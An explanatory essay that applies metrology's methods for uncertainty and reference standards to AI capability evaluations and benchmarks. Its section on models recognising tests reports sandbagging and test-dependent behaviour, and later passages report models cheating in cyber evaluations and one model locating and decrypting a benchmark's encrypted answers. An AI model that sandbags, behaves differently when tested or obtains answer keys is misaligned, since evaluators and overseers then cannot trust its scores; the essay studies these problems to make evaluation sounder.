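An engineer who needs the length of a steel bar about a metre long to the nearest millimetre can simply measure it, but to give the length to the nearest micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) the engineer also has to specify a temperature, because the bar grows by roughly 12 micrometres for each degree Celsius of warming. Laboratories working at 20 °C and 25 °C would get results about 60 micrometres apart, each correct for its own temperature. Metrologists treat an incomplete definition as a source of uncertainty in itself, which a better instrument cannot reduce.

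AI evaluators have more to specify, including how many attempts a score covers. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An evaluator could correctly report 20% by scoring single attempts or 89% by counting any success in ten. The 89% figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 20% figure matters more if the first failure sets off an alarm.

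*Best Practice* (2026), which members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July for outside evaluators, follows much the same order as metrology. It advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, then write a precise definition of the *construct*, the concept they want to measure, including what it leaves out. If the construct has several component skills, they should measure those separately. They should choose a benchmark only after settling these points.

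*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. A hacking test with ten pages of instructions partly measures the ability to follow long instructions. The Network warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score, and it advises them to justify the decision to automate.

In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed that evaluators should state their objectives before testing and include estimates of uncertainty. They did not agree on whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning an account of how the thing measured could lead to harm. An institute that tests for dangerous capabilities should have one, because otherwise it cannot tell whether it has defined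 the right measurand.

### How metrologists calculate uncertainty

National laboratories once had no common way of stating uncertainty, even though they already agreed on units such as the kilogram. In the late 1970s the BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 of them, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Nearly all wanted an agreed procedure, but they disagreed about what it should be. Experts from 11 laboratories drafted a short recommendation in 1980, and international bodies spent more than a decade turning it into a full guide, which they completed in 1993.

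The BIPM and seven other international organisations now maintain the guide, which metrologists call the GUM, through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) introduces the current version. The GUM's basic method has four steps.

1. *List the inputs.* The metrologist writes an equation that links the result to everything that could noticeably change it. For the greengrocer's potatoes, the mass is the reading on the display plus a correction for the scale's known error.
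2. *Evaluate each input.* Every input gets a *standard uncertainty*, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. A *Type A* evaluation uses statistics: if *n* repeated readings have a standard deviation of *s*, their average has a standard uncertainty of *s*/√*n*. A *Type B* evaluation uses other knowledge, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience. If the metrologist knows only that an error lies within ±*a* and has no reason to favour any value in that range, the standard uncertainty is *a*/√3.
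3. *Combine them.* For independent inputs, the combined standard uncertainty is

   u_c = √(c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + … + cₙ²uₙ²)

Each *u* is the standard uncertainty of one input. Each *c* is a sensitivity coefficient, which is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit.
4. *Expand the result.* The metrologist multiplies u_c by a coverage factor *k*, usually between 2 and 3, to get a range that should contain most of the plausible values. With *k* = 2, the range covers about 95% of them if they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The metrologist must report *k* so that other people can recover u_c and use it in their own calculations.

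The letters A and B describe only where a figure came from, not how reliable it is. A standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%, so an experienced engineer's judgement may be just as reliable.

The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. If they are not, the metrologist has to add terms for how they vary together. The equation must be close to a straight line over the range of the uncertainties, and calculating the final range requires the result to have a roughly normal distribution, or a related one called the t-distribution. When these conditions fail, metrologists can use a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws random values for all the inputs many thousands of times and records how much the result varies.

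A formula can't identify a source of error that the metrologist forgot to list. JCGM warns that leaving out an important source can lead to wrong decisions about whether a product meets its specification. It also says that evaluating uncertainty is neither routine nor purely mathematical, because it depends on detailed knowledge of the thing measured.

### An invented example

Suppose an institute gives a model 100 hacking tasks and the model solves 60, for a score of 0.60. The institute defines the measurand as the share of tasks of this kind that the model would solve with competent prompting and a perfect grader.

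The institute finds three sources of uncertainty. A different set of 100 tasks would have given a somewhat different score. Graders disagree about partial solutions, which could move the score by up to 0.04 either way. Other reasonable prompts and tools could move it by up to 0.08 either way.

| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Type A: √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) | 0.049 |
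| Grader disagreement, ±0.04 | Type B: 0.04 / √3 | 0.023 |
| Elicitation choices, ±0.08 | Type B: 0.08 / √3 | 0.046 |
| Combined | √(0.049² + 0.023² + 0.046²) | 0.071 |

With a coverage factor of 2, the institute reports 0.60 ± 0.14. If it considered only the choice of tasks, it would report 0.60 ± 0.10. When a benchmark score has an error bar at all, it usually covers only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

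The difference could change a decision. If a government had said it would act on any model able to solve 70% of such tasks, the narrower range would put this model just under the limit. The wider range runs up to 74%, so the institute can't rule out that the model is over the limit.

The institute can also use the table to decide where to spend money. Writing 900 more tasks would be expensive and would reduce the range only from ±0.14 to ±0.11. Halving the uncertainty about elicitation would reduce it to ±0.12 without any new tasks.

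Elicitation errors may not be symmetrical, though. If the measurand is the most the model can do, poor prompting makes the score too low and rarely too high. The institute might then judge that the true value lies between 0 and 0.16 above the observed score. Under the GUM method it would move its best estimate to 0.68, the middle of that range, and elicitation would still contribute 0.046 to the uncertainty. With the same observed score, redefining the measurand has raised the best estimate by 0.08, which is more than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

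The simple formula in the first row is unreliable near zero, where many scores on dangerous tasks lie. If a model fails all 50 tasks in a test, the formula gives an uncertainty of exactly zero. Yet a model with a true success rate of nearly 6% would fail all 50 about one time in twenty.

### Error bars that were too small

AI safety institutes should be cautious about their error bars, because physicists have worked on error bars for far longer and have still often made them too narrow. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986) compared published measurements of physical constants with later, better values. They counted a surprise when the newer value differed from the older one by more than 2.3 of the older result's standard deviations. With accurate error bars, about 2% of estimates would have been surprises, but 7% of 306 estimates of particle masses were. In nine other sets of 14 to 40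 estimates each, the rate of surprises ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

The physicist Raymond Birge, who reviewed other people's measurements of the speed of light, recommended a value of 299,796 km/s in 1929 and 299,776 km/s in 1941, each with an uncertainty of 4 km/s. The modern value is 299,792 km/s. His first recommendation was within its stated uncertainty, but the second, made with twelve more years of evidence, was off by four times that amount.

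Alfred Cornu had missed by less in 1876. His value, 300,400 ± 300 km/s, was off by about twice its error bar. Cornu was a careful experimenter. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, describe his 300-page report, which has at least 75 pages on possible errors in the method. He argued that each error was small enough for a measurement accurate to 0.1%, the precision he had set out to achieve, and gave that target as the uncertainty without adding up the errors' contributions.

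All of these results predate the GUM, and a modern metrologist would have combined Cornu's errors properly. But the GUM still relies on people to identify the sources of error and judge their sizes, and people are bad at judging the sizes. When psychologists ask experts or members of the public for ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time, the truth typically falls outside 20% to 45% of them. Particle physicists learned to distrust their own error bars after too many discoveries later disappeared. They adopted the "five sigma" rule and accept a discovery only if chance alone would produce so strong a signal at most about once in 3.5 million tries.

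The ±0.08 for elicitation in the invented example is the kind of judgement that tends to be too narrow. An institute can check its ranges by recording whether the new score falls inside the old range each time it retests a model with better tools. If new scores fall outside much more than one time in twenty, the institute should widen its ranges.

### What the American centre recommends

In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman of CAISI write that many evaluators do not say precisely what they have measured, and that some leave out error bars. A developer may claim "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark measured the accuracy of answers to maths problems. They list open questions, including how much results depend on the choice of prompt, how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, and how evaluators should identify and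 communicate the sources of uncertainty. They also ask for baselines, such as the scores of human experts, because without them a reader can't tell whether a score of 60% is impressive.

In January 2026 the centre answered some of these questions in a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks of language models. The public had 60 days to comment. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI based the draft partly on its experience testing frontier models with American companies.

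The draft's statistical advice draws on NIST's existing guidance for ordinary measurements, but covers less than the GUM would. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, the advice deals with two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the selection of test questions. CAISI acknowledges in the draft that the analysis may not account for prompt format or task conditions, which can shift the results. An evaluator could therefore follow the advice, report ±0.10 in the invented example, and leave the largest judgement call out of the range. A warning in the text is better than none, but a minister who reads only the headline figure won't see it.

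The Princeton researchers complain mainly about the measurand, the quantity being measured. They ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times, and found that agents with the same accuracy can differ in important ways. Of two AI agents with a 70% success rate, one may always fail the same 30% of tasks, which its owner can then avoid giving it, while the other may fail unpredictably on any task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but the researchers' overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. They want CAISI to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

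Reliability matters for agents that work unsupervised, such as one that issues refunds to a shop's customers. It matters less in a test of misuse, because a criminal can often discard the failures and try again.

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, is more technical and closer to metrology. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of it, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. These are separate measurands with separate uncertainties. If the model in the invented example gave the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy would be 0.60 with no sampling uncertainty, because that measure covers only the questions in the benchmark. The uncertainty of 0.049 applies to its generalised accuracy.

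NIST's statisticians tested their methods on results from 22 leading models on three public benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For those pairs, an evaluator could conclude that one model did better on the test, but not that it was better at that type of question.

They also recommend a family of methods called generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences. In a simple version, the evaluator assumes that

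log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution. The evaluator estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the answers. This usually gives narrower ranges for generalised accuracy than a simple average does, and it can expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned bore little relation to what the models found difficult. Either the models struggle with different things from people, or some of the labels are wrong.

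The narrower ranges require more assumptions about the questions. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and they should, because physicists' narrow ranges often turned out to be too narrow.

### AISI's statistics and the problem of elicitation

AISI has worked on several rows of the uncertainty table. It has published HiBayES, a statistical framework for evaluations with layered data, such as repeated attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects. It also has another framework for *autograders*, which are language models that mark other models' answers, and a protocol for running elicitation experiments. If an institute has people mark a sample of the same answers, it can measure an autograder's errors and correct for any consistent bias. The ±0.04 then becomes a Type A figure, based on data.

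Another AISI tool addresses the cost of testing. Evaluators normally decide in advance how many times to repeat each task, so they waste runs on tasks whose results are already clear and may run out of money before settling the others. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, free software that checks the results as they come in and stops sampling when the range around the estimate is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its planned length. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* sets out the underlying method, which keeps every question in the benchmark eligible for sampling.

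Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, since a single success at a dangerous task may be the most important finding of the test. The software therefore requires more data before stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%. AISI tried it in nine settings on public benchmarks, with three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance. It cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores.

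AISI admits that evaluators who initially plan fewer repetitions may save less. Optstop deals only with uncertainty that more sampling can reduce. If a model has the wrong tools, it will fail consistently, and Optstop will correctly report that further runs would add little. An institute could sensibly use the savings to give each remaining run a larger computing budget.

AISI reported in July 2026 that raising agents' computing limits changed the capability it measured, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A metrologist would treat the computing budget like the temperature of the steel bar. The institute can include the budget in the measurand ("the share of tasks solved with a budget of ten million tokens"), which gives a precise answer to a narrow question. Or it can leave the budget unspecified and accept a much wider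 range. It should not test at one budget and report the result as though it applied to all budgets.

The same choice applies to prompts, tools and settings. The Network sensibly advises evaluators to record every configuration they try and never to tune a prompt on the questions they will use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, plus a handful for early experiments. This split prevents an inflated score but makes the result less precise. If the institute in the invented example kept only 25 of its 100 tasks for the final test, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks would double to 0.098. A small benchmark may not have enough questions for both good elicitation and a precise result.

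Evaluators cannot control every test condition. The Network notes that a model's answers vary even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness, and that hosting companies may serve nominally the same model with different capabilities. It recommends recording the provider and comparing early results with published ones. Such differences can also lead laboratories to different results.

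Evaluators should remove successes obtained by cheating before calculating anything, rather than include cheating in the uncertainty table. A model might cheat by finding the answer file, for example, or by searching for the solution online. AISI found cheating in every one of its evaluations of cyber capability, according to a July 2026 report. Metrologists treat a misread dial as a mistake to find and correct, and never widen the error bar to allow for it. Evaluators should likewise look for cheating by reading the transcripts or searching them with software.

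### Can anyone measure a dangerous capability?

All these calculations concern a score, but a government wants to know how dangerous a system is. Hanna Wallach and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) that evaluators of generative AI face the same difficulty as researchers who study democracy or intelligence, because the concepts they measure are abstract, disputed, and impossible to observe directly. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to define the concept explicitly before they build a test, so that critics can dispute the definition separately from the questions.

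"Dangerous capability" has no unit, and a rise in score from 0.2 to 0.3 need not add as much danger as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. JCGM describes measurement as involving comparison with a measurement standard, and AI evaluators have no standard of danger to compare with. On a strict reading, then, a ± after a dangerousness score does not have the meaning it has in metrology.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a formal theory of AI measurement that draws on metrology, psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities) and mathematics. Part of the theory covers when numbers can represent a property. For example, a single capability score requires that if model A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A is at least as capable as C. If evaluators find that C beats A, no single number can rank the three correctly, and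 they would have to split "capability" into narrower abilities.

Institutes could usefully apply this test to results they already have. But Perrier only outlines a theory and acknowledges much of the difficulty of measuring AI. AI systems have many overlapping attributes, change as developers retrain them, and behave differently in different contexts. Evaluators can observe most of what interests them only indirectly.

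In a draft on its own AI research, NIST doubts that anyone could develop a single meaningful method for measuring all of AI, and prefers to build evaluations for the settings that need them most. It is probably right to do so, and has since begun to help other organisations design evaluations for their own needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that sets out a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around the concepts that matter to the organisation running it.

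Hardness testing in metrology partly answers the objection about units. To measure the Rockwell hardness of steel, a technician presses a diamond cone into it with a fixed force and records how deep the cone goes. Hardness in this sense is defined entirely by the procedure. National institutes still maintain hardness standards and state uncertainties for them, and engineers use the numbers because they have learned from experience which ones go with parts that last. A benchmark score can have the same status, with "the share of these tasks that this model solves with these tools" as its measurand.

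AI evaluators mostly lack experience of how test scores relate to real-world outcomes. Engineers have tested many steel parts until they broke, but no institute can run real attacks to see which benchmark scores go with successful ones. Uplift studies come closest. They compare people who have an AI system's help with people who have, say, only an internet search, and the difference can be measured in ordinary units, such as hours saved or extra successes per hundred attempts. But the participants are usually volunteers doing a safe substitute for the dangerous task, so researchers still have to argue that the results apply to real attacks.

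The GUM method therefore works almost unchanged for a score on defined tasks under defined conditions. It works fairly well for performance on similar tasks, if the tasks in the test are a reasonable sample of them. It doesn't work for the danger a model poses in the world, because the formula has no reliable inputs to combine, and a number with an error bar would mislead readers.

Beauchemin and Staley argue that investigating uncertainty is essential to measurement whether or not it produces a number. Hippolyte Fizeau published no uncertainty when he measured the speed of light in 1849. But he repeated the measurement 28 times, varied the speed of the wheel and the brightness of the light, and promised other scientists the details so that they could judge for themselves. An AI safety institute can do the same for its claims about danger by publishing the score with a calculated range and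 explaining in words why real attackers might do better or worse than the score suggests.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test. The cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. The laboratories' instruments were accurate, and repeating the tests would only have given a more precise figure for laboratory emissions.

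AI evaluators now have a similar problem, although usually nobody has designed the model to cheat. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers described models whose written reasoning before an answer included the inference that they were probably in a test. Some models behaved differently when they appeared to have made this inference. Small details can suggest a test, such as an oddly tidy company network or a question in the style of a known benchmark.

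Clues that a model is being tested are hard to remove. In April 2026, AISI reported running an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its own research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model disposed to behave differently in AISI's tests would have had the information to do so, though the experiment doesn't show that this agent changed its behaviour.

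A model might *sandbag*, which means deliberately performing below its ability, and so look less capable than it is. In a test of whether it follows instructions, it might behave unusually well. An error bar from repeated runs doesn't cover such an effect, because all the runs share it, and more of them give a narrower range around the wrong value. A metrologist might try to add a Type B allowance, but would need some idea of the effect's size and direction. AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging in December 2025, but evaluators have no agreed way to estimate the size of a suspected effect.

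Evaluators can run the same tasks with and without obvious clues that the model is being tested, and compare the results. If the results differ, the evaluators have found a problem and have some idea of its size. If the results match, the model may have ignored the clues, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. The Network cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of any mention proves little, and nobody yet has a dependable way to measure unstated recognition.

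Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions from Volkswagen's cars by measuring them on the road. The nearest equivalent for an AI institute is to compare its test results with records of the model's actual use. This usually requires the developer's help and comes too late for a decision about release. Until it can make that comparison, an institute should report alongside its result how often the model mentioned being tested and what clues the test gave that it was a test. It should also say that the stated range holds only if the model would have behaved the same way outside the test.

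## Making, guarding and retiring reference standards

An evaluator can define the measurand well, calculate the uncertainty correctly and still report a wrong score because a tool is broken. A chemist would catch such a fault by measuring a reference material and comparing the result with its assigned value. AI evaluators have only benchmarks, in which the answer key serves as the assigned value. Most benchmark builders rarely check the key after publishing it, whereas NIST treats every assigned value as something that can go wrong later.

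### Three tubes of DNA

NIST's Standard Reference Material (SRM) 2372a is a set of three small tubes of human DNA. A forensic laboratory has to know how much DNA it has extracted from a stain before it makes a profile, because too much or too little spoils the result. Romsos, Kline and colleagues (2018), in *Certification of Standard Reference Material 2372a Human DNA Quantitation Standard*, trace the need for such a standard to a 2004 study. Laboratories had measured DNA well enough for the profiling kits of the 1990s, but newer, more sensitive kits needed better measurements. Laboratories were calibrating with commercial DNA whose true concentration could differ from the label. In 2007 NIST began selling a standard, SRM 2372, against which suppliers and laboratories could check the DNA they calibrated with.

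NIST assigned the first version's values by measuring how much ultraviolet light the DNA absorbed, but the absorbance drifted. *Re-certification of NIST Standard Reference Material 2372* (Vallone and Kline, 2013) reports that it rose by 14%, 26% and 21% in the three components over six years. The DNA's double strands were separating, and single strands absorb more light; the DNA itself had not decayed. NIST stopped sales in March 2012, separated all the strands to put the DNA into one known state, measured it again, and resumed sales on 31 December with concentrations 9% to 14% higher. The usual forensic test, which copies DNA and times how fast the copies build up, had given much the same results throughout, so the tubes remained fit for forensic work even after they became unfit for calibrating ultraviolet instruments.

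When stocks ran out in 2017, NIST made the replacement from the white blood cells of four anonymous donors. It has three components: a man's DNA, a woman's DNA, and a mixture of one part male to three parts female. For each component, one person pipetted the solution into 2,200 tubes while a colleague checked that none had been missed and four others closed the lids.

Buyers get one tube of each component, so all 2,200 have to match. NIST tested a tube from each of the 22 storage boxes. One tube of male DNA gave a high reading. Staff measured its solution again, along with a second tube from the same box, concluded that they had probably made a mistake in preparing the sample, and left the reading out. With the original SRM 2372, two boxes that differed from the rest did have a real fault. Staff had filled those tubes after the stirring became inefficient, so NIST removed both boxes from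 stock. To test the new material's stability, staff kept tubes in a refrigerator, at room temperature and at 37 °C for eight weeks, and opened some of them repeatedly.

NIST assigned the new values by counting. A machine splits the diluted sample into thousands of droplets, copies any target DNA inside them, and detects which droplets contained some. A droplet may have started with two or more copies, so the number of positive droplets is too low a count. If the copies are scattered at random, the average number per droplet is

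λ = −ln(share of droplets with no target DNA)

Vallone and Kline give an example with 1,000 small chambers instead of droplets. If 594 contain DNA and 406 do not, λ, the average number of copies per chamber, is about 0.90, which gives about 900 copies in all. If the chambers hold 20 microlitres of a sample diluted tenfold, the original contained 450 copies per microlitre, with a 95% range of 415 to 489.

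The calculation depends on droplet size, and the manufacturer offered no traceable figure for it, so NIST had to develop a way of measuring droplets before it could measure the DNA. It also counted ten targets on eight chromosomes, because a donor may have extra or missing copies of any one stretch. As a check, staff measured the absorbance of the bulk solutions, and all three results fell inside the ranges NIST eventually certified. They also tried the material in 11 commercial test kits.

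NIST's certificate *Standard Reference Material 2372a Human DNA Quantitation Standard* (2024) gives the concentration of the male DNA as 49.8 ± 5.0 nanograms per microlitre. The value is valid until 1 October 2033 if the user keeps the tube cold and uses the contents as soon as they open it. NIST has revised the certificate three times since 2018. It changed the expiry date twice, and in December 2024 it added an agreement that buyers won't try to identify the donors.

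### What a user may do with each value

NIST grades every value it gives for a reference material. According to *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments of the NIST* (Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues, 2020), staff certify a value only when they are satisfied that they know what property it describes, that the material is uniform and stable, and that the value is accurate within its stated range, traceable and well documented. If the property, uniformity or stability is in doubt, NIST gives no value. If those three hold but accuracy, traceability or documentation falls short, it gives a non-certified value.

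Between 1987 and 2020, NIST divided non-certified values into "reference values", which had an incomplete uncertainty estimate, and "information values", which had no uncertainty estimate. It has since dropped both names. NIST's *Reference materials* now describes three products, which the table lists along with the two old grades.

| Grade | What NIST asserts | What a user may do |
|---|---|---|
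| Certified value, in a Standard Reference Material | "Our best assertion of truth", with an uncertainty and traceability | Calibrate or validate a method |
| Non-certified value, in a Reference Material or alongside certified values | The best available measurement, with an estimated uncertainty | Compare methods and check that one's own results stay steady, but not claim traceability |
| Reference value (until 2020) | A measurement with an incomplete uncertainty | The same as for a non-certified value |
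| Information value (until 2020) | A number without an uncertainty | Use it as background |
| Research-grade test material | A sample good enough for a study, usually with no value | Measure it and compare results with other laboratories |

Whether a reference value is certified can matter more than the width of its uncertainty range. SRM 2372a also has a non-certified value for the ratio of mitochondrial to nuclear DNA, which is 174 ± 4 in the male component, an uncertainty of about 2% compared with 10% for the certified concentration. The ratio looks more precise, but NIST based it on only a few assays and it is traceable only to those assays, so a user who compared only the ranges would trust the wrong value more.

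NIST also warns against using the same material both to adjust a method and to show that the method is right. If a chemist adjusts a method until it gives the right answer for a sample, measuring that sample again shows only that the method still works as it did before. AI developers have the same rule against testing a model on its training data.

NIST estimates that developing or renewing a certified reference material takes five to seven years, and in 2023 it had about four years' supply left of a widely used standard for human blood plasma. Partly because certification is slow, NIST introduced research-grade test materials, which it releases early and, according to NIST (2022), provides free in exchange for data and comments, much as it circulates draft guidance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, NIST skipped many months of its usual work to supply test makers with fragments of the virus's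 genetic material, and then surveyed the users. The category also suits samples that may never be stable enough to certify, such as the degraded DNA that forensic laboratories often work with.

Early feedback seems to help NIST choose projects. NIST's *Annual Report SRM FY2024* compares two groups of 28 projects. In the group that predated test materials, NIST stopped work on 13. In the group funded in fiscal year 2023, it had dropped only three by the start of fiscal year 2025, and 12 had reached production. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer group's success, because 13 of its projects were still in development and had had less time to fail.

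### Samples that behave like the real thing

A reference material can have a correct value and still mislead if it is not commutable. *Commutability* means that a reference sample and a real sample containing the same amount of a substance produce the same response in different measuring systems. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, stress that it holds only for particular pairs of methods, so a material that works for two blood analysers may fail with a third.

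When clinical laboratories open a new batch of reagent, they measure control samples with the old and new batches to see whether results have shifted. Greg Miller and colleagues examined 661 such changes in *Commutability Limitations Influence Quality Control Results with Different Reagent Lots* (2011). In about 41% of the comparisons, results for the control sample shifted by a significantly different amount from results for patients' samples. A laboratory that relied on the controls could have adjusted an analyser that was measuring patients' samples correctly.

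International standards can have the same defect. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* examines the standard for a virus that is dangerous to transplant patients. Patient samples are scarce, so producers grow the virus for the standard in tissue culture, and the standard did not behave in whole blood as it should. A standard that does behave like patients' samples can bring different methods into closer agreement. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* describes a blood test related to iron deficiency. Different methods disagreed about the same patient's sample by 1.6 to 8.1 milligrams per litre. After the makers calibrated their methods to a common standard, the disagreement fell to between 0.5 and 2.0.

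For a coding benchmark, the real samples are the jobs that programmers do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of software projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 coding tasks. In March 2026, METR reported that the maintainers would have rejected about half of these fixes. If maintainers rejected the same share of every model's passing fixes, the benchmark would still rank the models correctly. But a developer could raise its model's score by training it hard to pass automated tests, without the model producing any more fixes that a maintainer would accept.

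### The kilogram and its copies

Until 2019, a metal cylinder called the international prototype defined the kilogram. The BIPM kept it in a vault with six official copies, and staff rarely took it out. In a comparison that ended in 1992, metrologists found that the copies had gained on average about 50 micrograms relative to the prototype in a century. That is roughly the mass of a fingerprint, or 50 parts in a billion of a kilogram.

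Nobody could tell whether the prototype kilogram or its copies had changed. A balance shows only the difference between two masses, so the copies could have gained 50 micrograms, the prototype could have lost 50, or each could have accounted for part of the difference. The prototype weighed exactly one kilogram by definition, so if it had lost metal, the mass of everything else, expressed in kilograms, had increased. More copies would have exposed a single odd one, but cylinders that share an alloy, a vault and a cleaning method may all drift together. Metrologists needed a different kind of standard, and they now derive the kilogram from the Planck constant with two quite different experiments. Institutes have continued to compare their results since 2019.

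The BIPM also kept working standards, cylinders it used for everyday calibrations to spare the prototype. In 2014 it took the prototype out again and found that the mass unit it had been passing on was off by about 35 micrograms. The official copies, which it seldom used, had barely changed in mass relative to the prototype since the previous comparison. The likely cause of the error was wear on the working standards from repeated use.

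When scores on a public benchmark rise, the models may have improved or the answers may have leaked. A different kind of test can show which happened. *MathArena* (2025), by Mislav Balunović and colleagues, tested models on new competition problems as soon as the organisers released them, before any developer could have trained on them. By comparison, the models did suspiciously well on a 2024 competition whose problems had been online for a year.

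### Genome in a Bottle

The closest thing in metrology to building a benchmark is the work of Genome in a Bottle, a consortium that NIST has run since 2012. Machines that read DNA make mistakes, and so does the software that interprets their output. To count these mistakes, a laboratory needs a genome for which the right answers are already known.

NIST sells the genome as a physical sample. The first sample, in 2015, was DNA from a woman in Utah, and the consortium has since worked on six more people, in two families. The consortium also publishes free benchmark files for each person. One file lists the places where the person's DNA differs from a standard human genome. A second file lists the regions where the consortium trusts the first. A laboratory sequences the sample and compares its results with the first file, but counts errors only inside the trusted regions.

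No method reads a whole genome without error, so the consortium combines several. For the first benchmark, Justin Zook and colleagues merged 14 data sets from five sequencing technologies and looked for the reasons they disagreed. The consortium also releases drafts to developers, who compare them with their own results, inspect the disagreements and report which side was wrong. It considers a benchmark good enough when most of its disagreements with an accurate method's results turn out to be errors in those results. It then numbers the version and starts on harder regions. Version 4.2.1 covered 92% of one person's main chromosomes, up from 85% in an earlier version.

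The consortium's first trusted regions were the parts of the genome that were easiest to read, so early users were mostly scored on easy material. An AI benchmark that drops every disputed question could also be biased toward easy questions.

Developers can also tune their software to the genomes of seven well-known people. Some train software on these genomes directly, and Google's DeepVariant team has kept one chromosome out of training to use as a test. In a 2016 public challenge, organisers gave entrants one sample with known answers and another whose answers were still secret. In 2020, they withheld the answers for the parents of the second person, whose own answers were by then public. This was weaker protection, because a child shares half of each parent's DNA. AI evaluators who write "new" questions by rewording old ones have the same problem.

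### Leaked answers, high scores and wrong keys

SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after paying programmers to check the tasks. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang et al., 2025) tested whether models could identify the file containing a bug from the bug's description alone. They were right up to 76% of the time on the benchmark's tasks, but at most 53% of the time on similar projects outside it. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models from three companies could reproduce details of the official solutions, and it stopped using the benchmark for its own models. SWE-bench Verified had lasted 18 months, much less time than NIST takes to make a reference material.

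Encrypting a benchmark's answers doesn't always keep them from the model being tested. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that while Claude Opus 4.6 was working on hard web-search questions from the BrowseComp benchmark, it twice worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them.

Other benchmarks become too easy. When GPQA came out in November 2023, the best system scored about 39%. Two years later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. With so few questions, the choice of questions makes a score at that level uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so a model scoring 94% may be no better than one scoring 91%. Such a benchmark can still show that a cheap model has caught up with last year's best, but it can't rank the leading models.

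Wrong answer keys also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al.) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contained errors. A perfect model would lose most of those marks. Estimates are higher for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The benchmark's makers disputed the figure, but their own review found errors in about 18%.

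The way people build hard benchmarks makes this likely. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key, and the organisers keep only those where current models' answers don't match the key. If the models can answer 90% of the 950 sound questions, 95 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 bad ones remain too, because a correct answer won't match the key. The filtering therefore raises the error rate from 5% to about 34%.

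Audits can have the opposite bias. OpenAI found serious faults in 59% of the SWE-bench tasks it reviewed, but it reviewed only the 138 that one of its models often failed. If the others are sound, about 82 of the full 500 tasks are faulty, or 16%, which puts the ceiling for legitimate scores at about 84%. The best models were scoring about 81% at the time. A model that scores well above such a ceiling has probably been exposed to the answers.

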